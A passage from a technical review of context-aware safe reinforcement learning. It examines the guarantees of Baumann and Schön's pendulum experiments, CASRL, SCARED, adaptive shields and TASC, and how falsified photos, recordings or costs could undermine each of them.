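$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X,X)} + \overline{k(X_c,X_c)} - 2\,\overline{k(X,X_c)}.$$

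The function *k* measures the similarity of two readings, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. If both recordings come from the same weight, the three averages nearly cancel. The system accepts a candidate weight if the resulting value is below a set threshold. If no candidate passes, it treats the unknown weight as a new context. The system adds each identified photo to the classifier's data, so it should need fewer of these experiments over time.

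No finite recording can rule out a very small difference between two weights. Baumann and Schön therefore count two conditions as different contexts only if their squared MMD, given unlimited data, would exceed

$$\eta = 4\sqrt{\frac{2K}{r}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right),$$

where *K* is the largest value of *k* and *r* is the number of readings. They calculate that their 2,500 readings are enough to guarantee telling weight 2 from the other two conditions. Telling weight 1 from no weight would take about 350,000. At 200 readings a second, that is 29 minutes of recording instead of 12.5 seconds. The system identified the weight correctly every time anyway, but for this pair the guarantee does not explain its success.

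The guarantee may not cover the other pairs either. Consecutive readings are strongly related, so the system keeps only every 50th one, which leaves 50 of the 2,500. The proof applies only to those 50, so *r* = 50. With *K* = 1 and δ = 0.05, η is then 2.97, but the squared MMD can't exceed 2.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety theorem needs six assumptions, besides the requirement that contexts differ by more than η:

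| Assumption | Meaning for the pendulum |
|---|---|
| Reward and safety margin vary smoothly | A tiny change in the gain cannot suddenly make the pole drop |
| Measurement noise is random and limited | Reward and margin readings have no lasting bias |
| One setting is safe in every context | Some gain balances the bare pole and both weights |
| Motion is statistically steady | Readings taken far enough apart are nearly independent |
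| Context probabilities vary smoothly, with a known limit Γ | Similar photos usually show the same weight |
| The photo affects safety only through the context | Once the weight is known, the photo adds nothing about safety |

The shared safe setting may perform very badly, as in Baumann and Schön's example of a mobile robot that barely moves. Some machines have no such setting. If a pendulum's motor might be reversed, every correction is wrong for one of the two wirings, and the pendulum falls without correction.

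The limit Γ is also hard to check. Baumann and Schön estimated it for a simple artificial function with one input and used the same value for photos.

### Calculation: how the risk adds up

Under these assumptions, Baumann and Schön prove a lower limit on the chance that a single experiment causes no failure:

$$p_{\text{safe}}\;(1-\delta_{\text{class}})\;(1-\delta_{\text{MMD}})\;(1-\delta_{\text{safe}}).$$

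The three δ terms are the error probabilities for the classifier's error limit, the identification experiment and the safe search. If the system identifies the weight by experiment, the factors for the classifier and $p_{\text{safe}}$ drop out.

Suppose, for illustration, that each δ is 0.01 and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.8. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 0.99² = 0.980 after an identification experiment and 0.8 × 0.99³ = 0.776 after accepting a photo. If errors in different experiments are independent, the guaranteed probability of having no failure at all is:

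| Guarantee per experiment | 10 experiments | 100 experiments | 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.776 (photo) | 8% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.980 (identification) | 82% | 13% | below 0.001% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

These figures are lower limits. The theorem counts every wrong context as a failure, although a gain meant for another weight may still keep the pole up. It also doesn't account for photos whose weight is far more certain than the threshold requires. Still, a guarantee that seems reasonable for a single decision can be worthless over thousands of them.

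The identification experiment's reliability is easier to improve than the photo's. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% in the formula for η takes only 2.2 times as many readings. Raising $p_{\text{safe}}$ to 0.9999 would require an error limit below 0.0001, far lower than the classifier achieved.

### Results on the pendulum and in simulation

The real pendulum's pole never dropped. At first, the system had to identify every weight by experiment. Once it had 312 photos, it could recognise weight 2 with more than 70% confidence. The classifier made some mistakes, especially with few photos, but its error limits were wide in those cases. If the threshold was 0.8, as in the simulation, the system may rarely or never have relied on a photo. The perfect record is therefore mainly evidence for the identification experiments.

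In the simulation, the length and mass of the pole varied, and a noisy height measurement replaced the photo. SafeOpt without context information dropped the pole 55 times in 1,000 runs. Identifying the context before every run prevented all failures but doubled the total time. Using the classifier when it was confident enough also prevented all failures, and took somewhat less time than identifying the context every time.

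Another simulation used five heights, the closest two 0.125 apart, with measurement noise of 0.1. Raising the threshold reduced wrong classifications but required more identification experiments. Heights that were far apart caused no errors even at a threshold of 0.5.

Classifying photos of more varied objects takes far more data. With 1,000 training images of ten kinds of traffic sign, the lower limit on the probability barely reached 50% for the best-recognised sign. With 10,000 images, the classifier gave confident predictions for some signs but still not for others.

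### A false photo or a false recording

The guarantee does not hold if the data is falsified. If someone shows the camera a familiar photo of weight 2 while the pole carries no weight, the photo can pass the test, and SafeOpt then uses the region for weight 2. Replaying a recording made with weight 2 would cause the same error in the identification experiment. The wrong label would also enter the classifier's data and could affect later decisions.

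False data do less harm when they resemble nothing the system has seen before. An unfamiliar photo triggers an identification experiment, and an unfamiliar recording leads to a new context, for which the system has only the shared safe setting. To do more harm, an attacker has to imitate a known weight. Requiring the photo and the experiment to agree would make this harder, but photos would then no longer save time.

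### Safety constraints without a guarantee for each run

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) handles continuous contexts that change between episodes. Its method, CASRL, infers a distribution over contexts from the current episode and simulates many action sequences. It penalises sequences that may leave a known set of safe states, and ranks them by conditional value at risk (CVaR). A second check uses a model trained beforehand without disturbances.

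In simulation, CASRL broke the safety limits less often than a method that adapted by retraining its model during the episode. It still broke them sometimes, mostly when the pole and cart differed most from those in the first model or, in a task where a robot feeds a patient, when the patient's head moved forwards quickly. The limits are penalties in the planner's score, so they aren't formally guaranteed to hold even when the data is accurate. A false reading of the current state can corrupt the second check, but a false history can't, because the check doesn't use the history. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by predicting how the context will change and setting safety limits in advance. A false history could make those predictions wrong too.

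SCARED, the safe in-context method from Moeini and colleagues, limits the expected cost of each episode. In one test, the agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid with 25 invisible obstacles and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on one. It can locate obstacles only by hitting some of them, so "safe" here means a limited number of collisions. Because the limit applies to the average, a limit of 10 would allow nine episodes without a collision and one with 100.

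Moeini and colleagues prove that if their training converges, the policy meets the budget and has the highest possible return. The proof requires the expected costs of the task itself, but these can be measured during training only on the training tasks. The evidence for new tasks is therefore experimental. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, even when obstacles were near the edges instead of the centre. If an attacker hides half of the collisions, an agent that appears to keep to a budget of 10 collisions may actually have 20. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues the same goal with a policy trained on recorded data.

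*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents COSTA, a method that uses costs to infer which safety rules apply. It stops an exploratory run when the run's total cost passes a threshold. Hidden costs would therefore corrupt the inference and delay the stop.

### Shields that infer the context at run time

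A shield is a filter between the policy and the machine that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with an inferred context. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions. Fitting the weights to recent transitions gives the context estimate, which both the policy and the shield use.

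The shield keeps a safety distance based on the model's recent errors. In the experiments, it set a margin that about 98% of prediction errors should stay within. An action passes if its predicted distance from danger is more than twice this margin, ignoring a scaling factor. An action with a predicted distance of 0.30 m passes if the margin is 0.05 m, but not if it is 0.20 m.

If the margin really covers a share 1 − δ of the errors, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

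$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ reflects how often the shield fails to select a safe action. With δ = 0.02 and $\bar\epsilon$ = 0, this still allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000. With $\bar\epsilon$ = 0.1, it allows 118. The theorem does not determine $\bar\epsilon$, which can be as high as 1, so it gives no useful limit by itself.

The shield combined with safety-conscious training balanced return and safety better than six earlier methods in simulated navigation tasks with gravity, friction and other properties outside the training range. Those methods received the true hidden parameters in the main comparison. The full method took 5% to 45% longer to run than the basic policy.

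False readings can defeat the shield without causing large prediction errors. If an attacker shifts every reported position by 20 cm, the predictions may still match the reports, so the margin stays narrow while the robot is 20 cm closer to an obstacle than it appears. The paper warns of "false confidence" when its assumptions fail.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to SCARED. The shield predicts the remaining cost of each action and compares it with the remaining budget. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 keeps e⁻², or about 14%, of its usual weight, so it becomes less likely but is not ruled out.

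On the grid with hidden obstacles, the shield lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the return from 0.62 to 0.90. On a half-cheetah, it cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell from 253 to 154. The paper proves a limit on how much the predicted safety margin can shrink in one step, given the model's errors, but says the analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety". Falsified costs would corrupt both the context estimate and the count of the remaining budget.

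*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, 2025) starts from a formal proof instead. An expert specifies which actions are safe as a function of unknown parameters, and the shield permits more actions as data narrow those parameters down. This can give stronger assurance than a learned cost estimate, but the statistical inference still depends on genuine measurements.

### A certificate that covers false readings

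*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) gives a safety guarantee that holds when observations are falsified by up to a stated amount. The policy drives a simulated car using camera images. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles, and another uses those estimates to choose an action. The attacker may change every pixel by up to ε at each step.

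The algorithm, TASC, starts from a known state and works forwards:

1. It calculates a range that contains every position estimate the attacker could cause.
2. It finds every action the policy might choose within that range.
3. It simulates each action and repeats the calculation from the resulting state.

If no branch leads to a collision or to driving too close to another vehicle, the policy is safe against attacks of size ε, and TASC tries a larger ε. The guarantee holds as long as the calculated ranges include everything the attacker could achieve. TASC doesn't need to simulate every possible sequence of actions, because a small attack can change the policy's choice at only a few points. For sequences of 15 steps, it explored less than 0.001% of the full tree.

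Neither ordinary training nor a standard form of adversarial training produced a policy with a useful certificate. The method with the best overall balance of driving performance and certified safety trained the whole policy against attacks and also penalised errors in the position estimates under attack.

The certificate covers only 5, 10 or 15 steps and requires a deterministic environment and an accurate simulator. The training attacks changed each pixel by at most 3/255 of the brightness range, and substituting a photo of the wrong weight would be a far larger change. The simulator must also use the right context, so for the pendulum, TASC would have to check all three weights. The tested policies used only the latest image. A certificate for a policy with an encoder would have to track every context estimate that false readings could produce over time.
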